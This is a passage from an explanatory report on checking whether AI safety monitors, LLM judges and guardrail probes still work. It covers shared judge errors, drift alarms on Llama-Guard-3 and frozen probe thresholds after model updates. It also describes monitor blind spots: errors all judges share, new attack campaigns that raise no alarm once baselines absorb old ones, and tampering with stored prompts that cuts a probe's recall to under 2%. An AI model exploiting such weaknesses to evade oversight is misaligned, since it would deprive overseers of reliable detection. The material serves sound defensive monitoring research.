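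Shared errors that leave no contradiction can sometimes be found using the probes' confidence. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes both accepted by how close the less confident probe was to its threshold. Among the 10% closest to the threshold, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% in a random sample. The ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Reviewers can use it to decide which claims to check first, but an error that both probes make confidently will be at the bottom of the list.

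### Errors common to every judge

Adding more judges, or using their full scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved that an error common to all the judges cannot be identified from their scores and disagreement without an outside anchor or further assumptions. An anchor is a measurement of the same quality from a source other than the judges, such as a human label or the result of a program that checks the answer exactly.

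The proof treats each judge's score as the true quality plus that judge's error. If the true quality of a response is raised by any amount and every judge's error on it is lowered by the same amount, the scores don't change, and neither does the spread between them. For example, if three judges give a response 7, 8 and 9, the true quality may be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or it may equally be 5, with errors of +2, +3 and +4.

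It follows that low disagreement is weak evidence of low error. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a common part *c* and an independent part *u*. For *J* judges,

variance of the panel's average error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*

Adding judges reduces the contribution of *u* to the average error but not that of *c*, and *c* doesn't affect how much the judges disagree.

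So developers need an anchor, and the convenient choice is a stronger language model. Afrin and Shihab show that if the anchor makes random errors of its own, every judge appears to err whenever the anchor does, which looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Two anchors with independent errors can correct for this, because comparing the judges with each anchor separately cancels the anchors' noise. Afrin and Shihab suggest choosing anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a judge from outside the panel.

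An anchor that shares the judges' mistakes hides those mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company or architecture to grade the others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers right when it had made the same mistake. Sandoval and Topcu's safety probes relied on GPT-5-Nano's labels, so their accuracy could be overstated in the same way.

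Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tried to estimate how far an anchor shares the judges' errors instead of assuming it doesn't. With at least two judges and two anchors, the estimate has an exact formula, but only if a single common factor accounts for everything the judges' errors share. Available data can sometimes refute that assumption but never confirm it. The paper's own check rejected the assumption for both real panels tested, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, and for now the estimator works only in simulations.

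### What disagreement still proves

Disagreement remains useful for a more modest purpose. Each disagreement between two yes-or-no monitors still proves one error, however correlated their errors are. Counting errors over all the traffic gives

error rate 1 + error rate 2 = disagreement + 2 × share of items that both get wrong

In the example at the start of this section, monitors 1 and 2 disagree on 23.4% of items and are both wrong on 11.8%. The disagreement rate plus twice the shared error rate is 47%, which is the sum of their true error rates, 19% and 28%. Developers see only the disagreement rate, but it tells them that the two error rates add up to at least 23.4%, so at least one monitor is wrong on at least 11.7% of items. The three-monitor estimate of 9.6% for monitor 1's error rate had no such guarantee.

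*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm. Developers set a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every label. A program then goes through every possible count of items per label and works out how accurate each judge could be, given its answers. If none of these counts would let all the judges reach the minimum, at least one judge must be below it. The method doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent, so correlated errors can't cause a false alarm.

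In the worked example, two judges evaluate 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. One judge is GPT-4 and the other is the combined vote of the benchmark's authors. Each could prefer answer A, prefer answer B, or call a tie. A second paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, also uses this example.

| | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
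| GPT-4's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| The most favourable answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most the authors could have right | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 4 |
| Most GPT-4 could have right | 4 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these counts trigger an alarm for any standard above 46%, but that threshold is too low. Under the answer key in the table, both judges could be right at least two thirds of the time on every label, so the counts don't prove a failure at a standard of 50% or 60%. They justify an alarm for any standard above two thirds. For both judges to exceed two thirds on every label, the answer key could contain at most 5 As, 14 Bs and 4 ties, which account for only 23 of the 25 items.

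The corrected figure also shows how lenient the method is. According to the paper, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on only about 14% of the ties, yet the method would not have alerted a developer who required 60%. Comparing the judges' verdicts item by item, instead of using only their totals, can in general rule out more possibilities, but it doesn't lower the threshold here.

If the judges agree on every item, the alarm can never go off. The answer key could match all of their verdicts, none of them, or any number in between, so any shared accuracy from 0% to 100% fits the data. The method also assumes that the items have right answers. When the alarm does go off, it doesn't show which judge is at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the method to a smoke alarm, which can't show what is burning or how to put it out.

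When harm is rare, most of the errors revealed by disagreement between monitors are false alarms, which matter less than missed harm. If two monitors each flag 80% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors, they disagree on about 19,830 of the million transcripts, and only 32 of those are harmful. Reviewing the transcripts that only monitor 2 flagged would still find 16 of the 20 harmful ones that monitor 1 missed.

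When monitors share errors, comparing them reveals fewer mistakes. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, when the more accurate probe made a mistake, a second probe disagreed with it only about 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, both probes accepted the same false claim.

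## Does score drift mean the detector has got worse?

Developers can notice a change in deployment without a second monitor by testing whether the distribution of a detector's scores there differs from the distribution on the validation data. A difference shows that the traffic has changed, but not whether the detector's recall or false-alarm rate has changed, or by how much. Scores can shift when deployment includes an unfamiliar kind of transcript, even if the detector classifies those transcripts perfectly, and they can stay the same while it misses a new kind of harm.

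### Comparing two sets of scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For each possible score, developers calculate the share of validation items at or below it and the share of deployment items at or below it. The test statistic is the largest difference between these two shares. With *n* validation items and *m* deployment items, and no real change, the statistic exceeds this limit in about 5% of tests:

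limit = 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*n* × *m*))

Suppose a detector has scored 1,000 items of each kind. The table shows the shares at four scores, although the test checks every score.

| Score | Validation items at or below | Deployment items at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| 0.3 | 85% | 78% | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 93% | 89% | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

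If the largest gap is the 7 points at a score of 0.3, it exceeds the limit of 6.1 points, and the test detects a change. With 500 items of each kind, the limit would be 8.6 points, and the same gap would not count as a change. With a million of each, the limit would be 0.19 points, so even a trivial difference would count.

The test shows only that more items now score above 0.3. Harmful transcripts may have become more common while recall stayed the same. Users may have started discussing a harmless topic that tends to score high, which would raise the false-alarm rate. An update to the monitored model may have changed how it writes. Solozobov notes that financial firms often use a fixed limit instead, such as 0.2 on the population stability index, and that such rules of thumb have no known error rates.

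### Adding up evidence item by item

The KS test compares two batches of fixed size. For an alarm that sounds soon after a change, developers can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. They choose an event that should become more frequent if the detector gets worse, such as a low-confidence verdict. They measure its usual rate and pick a higher rate that would be worth detecting. Each new item then changes a running total:

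if the event occurs, add ln(higher rate / usual rate)

if it does not, add ln((1 − higher rate) / (1 − usual rate))

The second quantity is negative. Whenever the total would drop below zero, developers reset it to zero, so a long quiet period can't offset later evidence. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose the usual rate is 5% and the higher rate is 10%. Each event adds 0.693 to the running total, and each item without one subtracts 0.054. At the usual rate, the total falls by 0.017 per item on average and keeps returning to zero. At the higher rate, it rises by 0.021 per item on average and passes a threshold of 5 after roughly 240 items. The total tends to climb at any lasting rate above about 7.2%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes a real increase take longer to detect.

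A CUSUM alarm is evidence that the chosen event has become more frequent. How strongly it suggests that the detector has got worse depends on how closely that event is tied to the detector's errors.

### The label-shift correction

Under label shift, developers can use a change in the flag rate to estimate how common harm has become. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. It flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. If the only change is that pneumonia has become more common, the new flag rate can be used to estimate its new prevalence.

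For a detector with two verdicts, Lipton and colleagues' method reduces to the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which divides the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate by recall minus the false-alarm rate. With more classes, developers solve a set of equations based on the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each verdict. The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but label shift must hold, the validation data must include every class that occurs in deployment, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. For a two-verdict detector, the matrix is invertible as long as recall differs from the false-alarm rate. Epidemiologists published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.

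They also prove that under these conditions the mix of verdicts changes if and only if the mix of classes does, so a KS test on the classifier's outputs tests for a change in prevalence. But recall can't have changed under these conditions, because label shift assumes it stays constant.

Suppose a detector had a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% in validation, and now flags 1.8% of a million transcripts. The table shows what this flag rate implies if recall is still 80% and if it has fallen to 40%.

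| Recall | Implied prevalence | Harmful transcripts caught | Harmful transcripts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | about 8,100 | about 2,000 |
| 40% | 2.1% | about 8,200 | about 12,300 |

The number of misses differs sixfold, but the number of alarms is identical, so the flag rate can't show which row is true.

The full distribution of scores provides a partial check on the label-shift assumption. Suppose that in validation, 9% of harmless transcripts and 10% of harmful ones had middling scores. Under label shift, any mixture of the two must have between 9% and 10% middling scores. If 14% of deployment transcripts have middling scores, and the samples are large enough to rule out chance, the assumption is false. But this check can't detect a new kind of harmful transcript that scores exactly as harmless ones do, because the scores would still fit a mixture of the two validation distributions.

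### Drift alarms on a safety classifier

Sandoval and Topcu tested drift alarms on Llama-Guard-3, using the probes on its activations that estimate the chance that each verdict is right. Their monitor runs four CUSUM counters. For "safe" verdicts, one counts those with an estimated chance below 0.5 and another those below 0.95. Two more do the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The lower cut-off picks out verdicts that the system would reverse, and the higher one makes the monitor more sensitive.

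They held out ten categories of harm from the probes' training, including fraud, violence and disinformation. Each run began with 2,000 items of ordinary traffic from the WildGuardMix dataset. Over the next 19,000 items, the share drawn from one held-out category rose steadily from zero to 30%. They called the held-out items attacks, although nobody was adapting the content to get past the classifier. They used ten random seeds for each category, giving 100 runs.

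They set the alarm thresholds by replaying ordinary traffic and allowing a nominal false-alarm rate of 30%. They used the same rate for a KS test that compared sliding windows of the classifier's scores with its scores on ordinary traffic, and for an alarm based on average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC estimates the error rate as the share of items whose confidence is below a threshold, so for this alarm they ran a CUSUM that treated each low-confidence verdict as an event.

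| Alarm | Attack runs detected | Median attack share at first alarm | False alarms in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on correctness estimates | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| CUSUM on ATC | not reported | not reported | 90 of 90 |

The correctness monitor was slightly faster than the KS test but produced more false alarms. Its median ranged from 6.3% to 15.8% across categories. On the published schedule, the attack share reaches 11.5% after about 7,300 items, about 420 of them attacks. The 90 clean runs were different random versions of a single stream, so the 14 false alarms are weaker evidence about other traffic than they would be if the runs came from 90 separate streams.

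ATC failed as an alarm because two samples of ordinary traffic differed slightly. Low-confidence items made up 6.1% of the calibration sample and 7.3% of the live clean traffic. An accuracy estimate off by 1.2 points could still be useful, but a CUSUM keeps adding up that discrepancy until the total passes the threshold. When Sandoval and Topcu allowed a false-alarm rate of only 5% and set the threshold by replay, ATC raised false alarms in 8 of 90 runs. They do not report how many attacks it would have detected at that setting.

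The natural attack categories mostly caused misses, and in every run the first alarm came from a counter for "safe" verdicts. To test the opposite error, the researchers built two campaigns from harmless items that the classifier blocked, one using the judge's labels and the other using human labels. The monitor detected both in all ten runs, at a median share of 5.7%, and the first alarm always came from a counter for "unsafe" verdicts. The first alarm therefore helps show which kind of error has become more common, which the KS test can't do because it only detects a shift in scores.

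The experiment could not establish whether either alarm distinguishes harmful drift from harmless drift, because every campaign added errors and the clean runs contained no new category. A fair experiment would also include new categories that the classifier handles well. The KS test succeeded even though Llama-Guard-3's score gives little indication of which verdicts are misses, so the test may have responded mainly to unfamiliar content.

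### What happened after the alarms

Sandoval and Topcu followed up 100 alarms with labelled audits, again using ten categories and ten seeds. After each alarm, they drew up to 300 fresh items with the same share of attacks as the traffic at the time. They refitted the probes using the judge's labels for these items, then tested the updated system on a separate set of 300 labelled items. An update passed if recall was no more than five points below its level before the drift and the false-alarm rate was no more than five points above its own. If the update failed, they enlarged the audit, up to 1,200 labels. If no update passed within that limit, the next step was to fine-tune the classifier.

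The updates passed in 79 of the 100 cases, 64 of them on the first audit. The median number of labels used was 600, including 300 for the test.

These audits also show that at least 35 of the 100 alarms came before any serious loss of recall, while measured recall was still within five points of its earlier level. Of the 79 successful updates, 44 improved recall compared with the old probes on the same test items, 27 left it unchanged and 8 lowered it. In the 35 cases without an improvement, the new probes met the recall standard but did no better than the old ones, so the old ones must have met it too. The true number could be higher, because some of the 44 systems whose recall improved may also have been within the limit before the update. Each measurement was rough, with a standard error of three to seven points.

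When the researchers let the audits grow until the data ran out, 87 of the 100 cases passed. One of the other 13, which involved disinformation, had still not passed after 3,720 labels, so they fine-tuned the classifier. Its recall rose from 76% to an average of 83%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%. On a larger test set of 2,820 items, the original classifier with refitted probes met the standard. It failed again on a new 300-item test, but that test contained only 47 unsafe items, so each one changed measured recall by about two points. The alarm was right that the traffic had changed, but even hundreds of labels had led to the wrong conclusion about whether the system was still good enough.

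Real deployments face one change after another, so Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of campaigns. After each successful repair, they added the latest attack category to the reference traffic and recalibrated the monitor. The sequences ended after four, three, three, two and zero successful repairs. Three ended when an update could not pass within the label budget.

The other two ended because a new campaign raised no alarm. One involved fraud and came after four repaired campaigns, when earlier attacks already made up 54% of the reference traffic. The other involved material harm and came after three, when they made up 43%. Both categories had set off the alarm in all ten runs when they arrived in ordinary traffic. In the later runs, the baseline already included the old attacks, and the rising share of new ones did not push the monitor's counts above it.

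In this system, an alarm leads to an audit, which provides the labels that show whether performance has fallen. Without an alarm there are no new labels, so, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can confirm that a campaign that raised no alarm was harmless. Updating the baseline prevents repeated alarms about a change that developers have already dealt with, but it can also make the next change harder to detect.

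### How rare a change can a score test detect?

The alarms on Llama-Guard-3 typically went off when attacks made up more than a tenth of the traffic. In the million-transcript example, one transcript in 10,000 is harmful. The KS test cannot realistically detect a change that small, no matter which detector is used.

Suppose a share *e* of the traffic changes and the rest stays the same. At any score, the cumulative share in the new traffic is then

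new share = (1 − *e*) × old share + *e* × share among the changed items

The gap between the new and old shares is *e* times the difference between two numbers that each lie between zero and one. It can never exceed *e*. If the validation set is so large that its own sampling error is negligible, the test's 5% limit is 1.36/√*m* for *m* deployment items. Setting this equal to *e* gives

*m* = 1.85 / *e*²

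| Share of traffic that changes | Items needed for the largest possible shift to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 11.5% | 140 |
| 1% | 18,500 |
| 0.1% | 1.85 million |
| 0.01% | 185 million |

Even in the best case, detecting a change in one of every 10,000 items therefore requires about 185 million items, more than a third of the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched. With equal numbers of validation and deployment items, developers would need about 370 million of each. If the changed items moved the distribution by only a tenth of the maximum, developers would need 100 times as much data.

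Other tests can be more sensitive if developers know which scores the new harmful transcripts are likely to get. Suppose all of them score above a threshold that only 1% of existing traffic exceeds. Counting the items above that threshold would reveal the increase after about 4 million items. But the detector would then flag all the new transcripts, so this test works best for harm that the detector already catches. If the new transcripts score exactly as harmless ones do, the score distribution doesn't change, and no test of the scores can detect them, however much traffic there is.

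### When novelty and error come apart

Research outside AI safety has found that novelty can be a poor guide to error. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compares alarms for a model that processes radio signals, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar traffic. An alarm based on changes in the model's activations went off in 59% of time windows from an unfamiliar type of radio channel, though the model's error there was almost the same as usual. An alarm based on the inputs went off in 43% of windows from a channel where the error was lower than usual, but in only 13% of windows from one where it was much higher.

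Content moderation is a closer comparison. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked several signals at once for classifiers of toxic comments. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and applied it to comments from 2017. In another, they trained one on the Jigsaw dataset and applied it to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers.

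| Signal | Needs labels or annotations | Later Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the text | No | No alarm | No alarm |
| Classifier's uncertainty | No | No alarm | Alarm |
| Mean toxicity score | No | No alarm | Alarm |
| Share of comments flagged | No | No alarm | Alarm |
| Attacks on identity groups | Yes | Alarm | Not available |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |

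On the later Civil Comments, missed toxic comments rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments, but none of the label-free signals raised an alarm. The mean toxicity score and the share of comments flagged barely changed. Recall may not have fallen, because the share of missed comments can also rise when toxicity becomes more common. Either way, developers who relied on the label-free signals would not have known about the additional misses.

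On DynaHate, the missed share rose by 13.1 points and three of the four label-free signals raised an alarm. The fourth, the distribution of the text itself, came close to its limit. These signals can reveal a large failure on unfamiliar data, at least when the classifier also becomes less certain or changes what it flags.

Xin and colleagues assume that developers have some information about the misses. In their experiments, this information came from true labels. For live use, they suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews, weak labels or disagreement between models, but did not test these. They also used labels to update the classifiers. With 800 labelled examples, most chosen because they looked risky or uncertain, recall on DynaHate rose from 71% to 85%.

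### Tracking estimated errors

An alarm can target harmful drift more directly by tracking estimated errors instead of inputs or scores. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's error on each item. The predictions can be rough, because the method uses them only to separate items with large errors from the rest.

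Developers use labelled validation data to look for a cut-off on the predicted error that selects many large errors and few small ones. In deployment, they track the share of items above the cut-off and subtract both the share they estimate from validation to be false detections and an allowance for sampling error. The alarm sounds when the remainder exceeds the level expected from validation. The allowance remains valid however often they check, so checking after every item does not inflate the false-alarm rate.

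The guarantee requires that items wrongly marked as large errors make up no greater share of deployment traffic than they did of the validation data. This assumption limits false alarms but not misses, so if a detector makes a new kind of mistake and the error model predicts that its verdicts are right, the tracked share won't rise.

Amoukou and colleagues created shifts by removing certain groups from the main models' training data and gradually reintroducing them in deployment. The alarm detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false. The error models were apparently trained on data that still included the missing groups, so they could learn where the main models were weak. Developers would not have such data for a kind of misalignment they had not foreseen.

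One test with natural shifts used income classifiers trained on 2014 census data from individual US states and applied to other states and later years. Only 1.9% of the alarms were false, so an alarm was good evidence of a problem. But the method caught only 48% of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm did little to rule out a problem.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that a classifier's accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It approves the classifier only if the data provide strong evidence against that hypothesis, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". A typical drift test does the reverse, treating the detector as unchanged until there is evidence of a change. The filter's default is sensible for safety, because a lack of data can't count in the detector's favour.

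The filter uses a small model to estimate how likely each prediction is to be right from the classifier's outputs, such as its highest class probability and how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. It then compares the mean estimate on validation data with the mean on new data. Its guarantee holds only if these estimates are calibrated on the new data or developers know how far off they are. Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift and assume that nobody is trying to manipulate it.

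The filter was tested in nearly 29,000 experiments on classifying land use from satellite images. It never approved the classifier in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points. It also made the right decision in 93% of experiments on toxic comments, but the new comments came from the same distribution as the validation data, so this result provides little evidence about drift.

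The filter is based on overall accuracy, so it is unsuitable when misalignment is so rare that missing it barely affects accuracy. Even with a margin of a tenth of a percentage point, the filter could correctly approve a detector that catches no misalignment.

### Separating harmless change from harmful change

Labels from deployment let an alarm directly detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tolerates mild covariate shift but sounds an alarm when the model's errors become unusual.

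For each newly labelled item, WATCH calculates a p-value by comparing the model's error with its errors on earlier items. If nothing has changed, the p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. WATCH starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the p-values will not be spread evenly. If nothing has changed, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units, so reaching 100 is strong evidence of a change.

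An ordinary version of this alarm can sound when the inputs change harmlessly. WATCH avoids this by giving more weight to earlier items that resemble the new traffic. A second alarm, which uses only the inputs, helps identify the cause. If both alarms sound, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weighting to work. If only the main alarm sounds, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

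The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the weights are correct and that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. In experiments on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116 to 190 items, compared with 537 to 803 for a comparable method that tracked the model's errors. On the medical data, WATCH also avoided false alarms during a mild change in the inputs, unlike the unweighted version.

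*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) argues that monitors without any true labels need a calibrated model to guarantee their false-alarm rate and usually need many samples. It proposes using predicted labels for most items and a small set of true labels to correct the bias in the predicted ones.

Labels can distinguish harmful from harmless drift, but WATCH's short detection delays come from tasks where every label is informative about the model's errors. When harm is rare, hardly any randomly chosen transcript is informative about recall.

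## Can false alarms be estimated when misses cannot?

Because harm is rare, nearly every randomly chosen transcript is harmless. Developers can therefore estimate the false-alarm rate much more easily than recall, often without labelling anything new.

### Why harmless examples are enough

The false-alarm rate depends only on how a detector scores harmless items. Rearranging the equation for the flag rate gives

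false-alarm rate = (flag rate − prevalence × recall) / (1 − prevalence)

In the million-transcript example, the flag rate is 1.0079% and the prevalence is 0.01%. These figures are consistent with any recall from zero to 100%, but across that range the false-alarm rate stays between 0.998% and 1.008%. If developers know only the flag rate and that at most one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, recall could still be anything, and the false-alarm rate must be between 0.91% and 1.01%.

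These bounds are narrow only when harm is much rarer than alarms. They also can't show whether a change in the false-alarm rate came from the detector or the traffic. Developers can separate the two by storing a set of harmless examples and rescoring it after every update. The examples stay the same, so any change in the share flagged must come from the update.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) applies this idea to security software, where attacks change quickly and are hard to list but legitimate traffic is plentiful and fairly stable. The method sets a detector's thresholds using only its scores on harmless inputs and refits them at each release. In a test on card fraud, a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of legitimate transactions flagged 0.1005% of 139,315 new ones. However, the new transactions came from the same dataset as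 those used to set the threshold, and Berlin notes that a change in legitimate behaviour would shift the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

Lower false-alarm rates take more harmless examples to estimate. By Berlin's rule of thumb, estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 examples, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. A looser guarantee takes fewer. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that developers need at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 5%. If the true rate were above 5%, the chance of no alarms in 59 cases would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%.

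That guarantee holds only if new harmless cases resemble the old ones. In the same paper, thresholds set on 100 harmless cases for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Each case covered up to ten attempts at a task and counted as a false alarm if the detector flagged any safe attempt. Developers also have to decide whether to count false alarms per attempt or per case, because a 5% rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten independent attempts.

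### A frozen threshold on an updated model

A probe depends on the activations of the model it monitors, so updating that model can change the probe's scores even if the probe and the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then kept each probe and threshold fixed and replaced the monitored model with a newer public version. They tested 16 updates, and tested two of them again on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total.

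The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the original model. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and AUROC changed by no more than that in any other case.

If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking of the items doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same. But the threshold hasn't moved, so more items now exceed it.

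Suppose scores for harmless items are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful items are normally distributed with mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless items. The table shows what happens if every score moves by one standard deviation.

| Change in every score | False-alarm rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
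| None | 1.0% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Up by 1 | 9.2% | 88% | 0.96 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 20% | 0.96 |

Shire and Kim observed both kinds of shift. Recall rose in all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled, so these shifts added review work but not misses. The opposite happened in one case, an update from one instruction-following version of Mistral-7B to the next. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their former rate and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC barely changed. Developers who tracked only false alarms might have mistaken the update for an improvement.

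These results don't show how often updates cause such damage. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first nine cases, most of which replaced a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions) with its instruction-following version. The other nine cases mostly started from models that already followed instructions, but they also used a different prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference. All the models had at most about 9 billion parameters.

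### Estimating the new rate from the mean and spread

With a 1% threshold and 1,000 stored harmless prompts, only about ten prompts score above the threshold, so a direct count is noisy. The estimated-rate check of Shire and Kim uses all 1,000 scores. It calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ before and after the update, then treats the scores as normally distributed:

estimated ratio = P(*Z* ≥ (*T* − μ_after) / σ_after) / P(*Z* ≥ (*T* − μ_before) / σ_before)

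Here *T* is the frozen threshold and *Z* is a standard normal variable. The researchers average the ratio over five versions of the probe, each trained on a different sample of the data. The check raises an alarm if the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, the upward shift gives a ratio of about 9.

The false-alarm rate depends on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. If the mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to 6%. In the second set of updates, adjusting the old scores for changes in both mean and spread reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, compared with 73.0% when adjusting for the mean alone.

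Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer (a stage of the model's computation) from the first set of updates. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-alarm rate on separate harmless prompts had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. About two thirds were damaged.

They compared the check with several alternatives. One was the rule in Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), which counts a probe as stale if an update lowers its AUROC by at least 0.05 or leaves it below 0.70.

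| Method | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| KS test on the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The KS test flagged nearly half of the undamaged combinations because it responds to any shift in the scores, even one far from the threshold. The estimated-rate check did much better, but it is unclear whether it is better than a simple count, which detected slightly more damage and raised slightly more needless alarms. The researchers give no confidence intervals for these figures.

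The AUROC rule detects a different failure, in which the probe gets worse at ranking harmful items above harmless ones. Duan found large drops in AUROC in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, but in at most 3.3% after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Shire and Kim found much smaller AUROC changes after fine-tuning and could not explain the difference.

If the false-alarm rate has changed, developers can set a new threshold using the same stored prompts. In the first nine cases, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recall can still be lower than before the update, even when the false-alarm rate is back on target. After the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise in false alarms, recall fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% at the new threshold, and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the second dataset.

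The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, those ten used up the 1% false-alarm allowance. The new threshold was therefore above every harmless prompt's score, and the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### The choice of harmless examples

A detector's false-alarm rate can differ greatly between kinds of harmless traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. Tsatsos (2026) found in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

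An average over stored prompts can therefore miss a rise in false alarms on one kind of request. In Shire and Kim's experiments, replacing Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini raised the false-alarm rate by only 17% on general harmless prompts but more than doubled it on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. If users of a deployed model often ask about poisons for legitimate reasons, the stored set should include such questions in about the same proportion.

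The choice of harmless examples also affects reported recall, because harder examples require a stricter threshold. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a guard model, with false alarms limited to 1%. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless set consisted of ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless set was XSTest.

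### Finding false alarms among the alerts

Stored examples help estimate how many false alarms a detector raises, but they don't show which of today's alarms are false. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, rank alarms so that reviewers see the likely false ones first. They use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on known examples of one class (here, "safe") and an unlabelled mixture of both classes (here, the alarms).

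For each of four combinations of monitor and benchmark, the researchers had 40 agent runs that were known to be safe and that the monitor had not flagged. These runs don't represent false alarms, which are safe runs that the monitor flagged. A classifier trained only to separate the 40 runs from the flagged runs would mostly learn to reproduce the monitor's decisions.

To counter this, the method first shifts the internal representations of the known safe runs towards the boundary between flagged and unflagged runs. During training, it reduces the penalty for ranking an alarm as safe if that alarm is plausibly false. Finally, it trains three classifiers from different starting points, trains a single classifier to reproduce their median ranking, and adjusts the result using similarities among the alarms.

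Of the 510 alarms in the test sets, 239 were false. The table shows the number of false alarms that reviewers would find, averaged over three training runs for methods that involve training.

| Order of review | False alarms in the first 27 | False alarms in the first 104 |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 22.7 | 65.0 |
| Language model asked to judge each run again | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA, an earlier positive-unlabelled method | 17.0 | 53.3 |
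| Monitor's own score | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| Random order (expected) | 12.6 | 48.9 |

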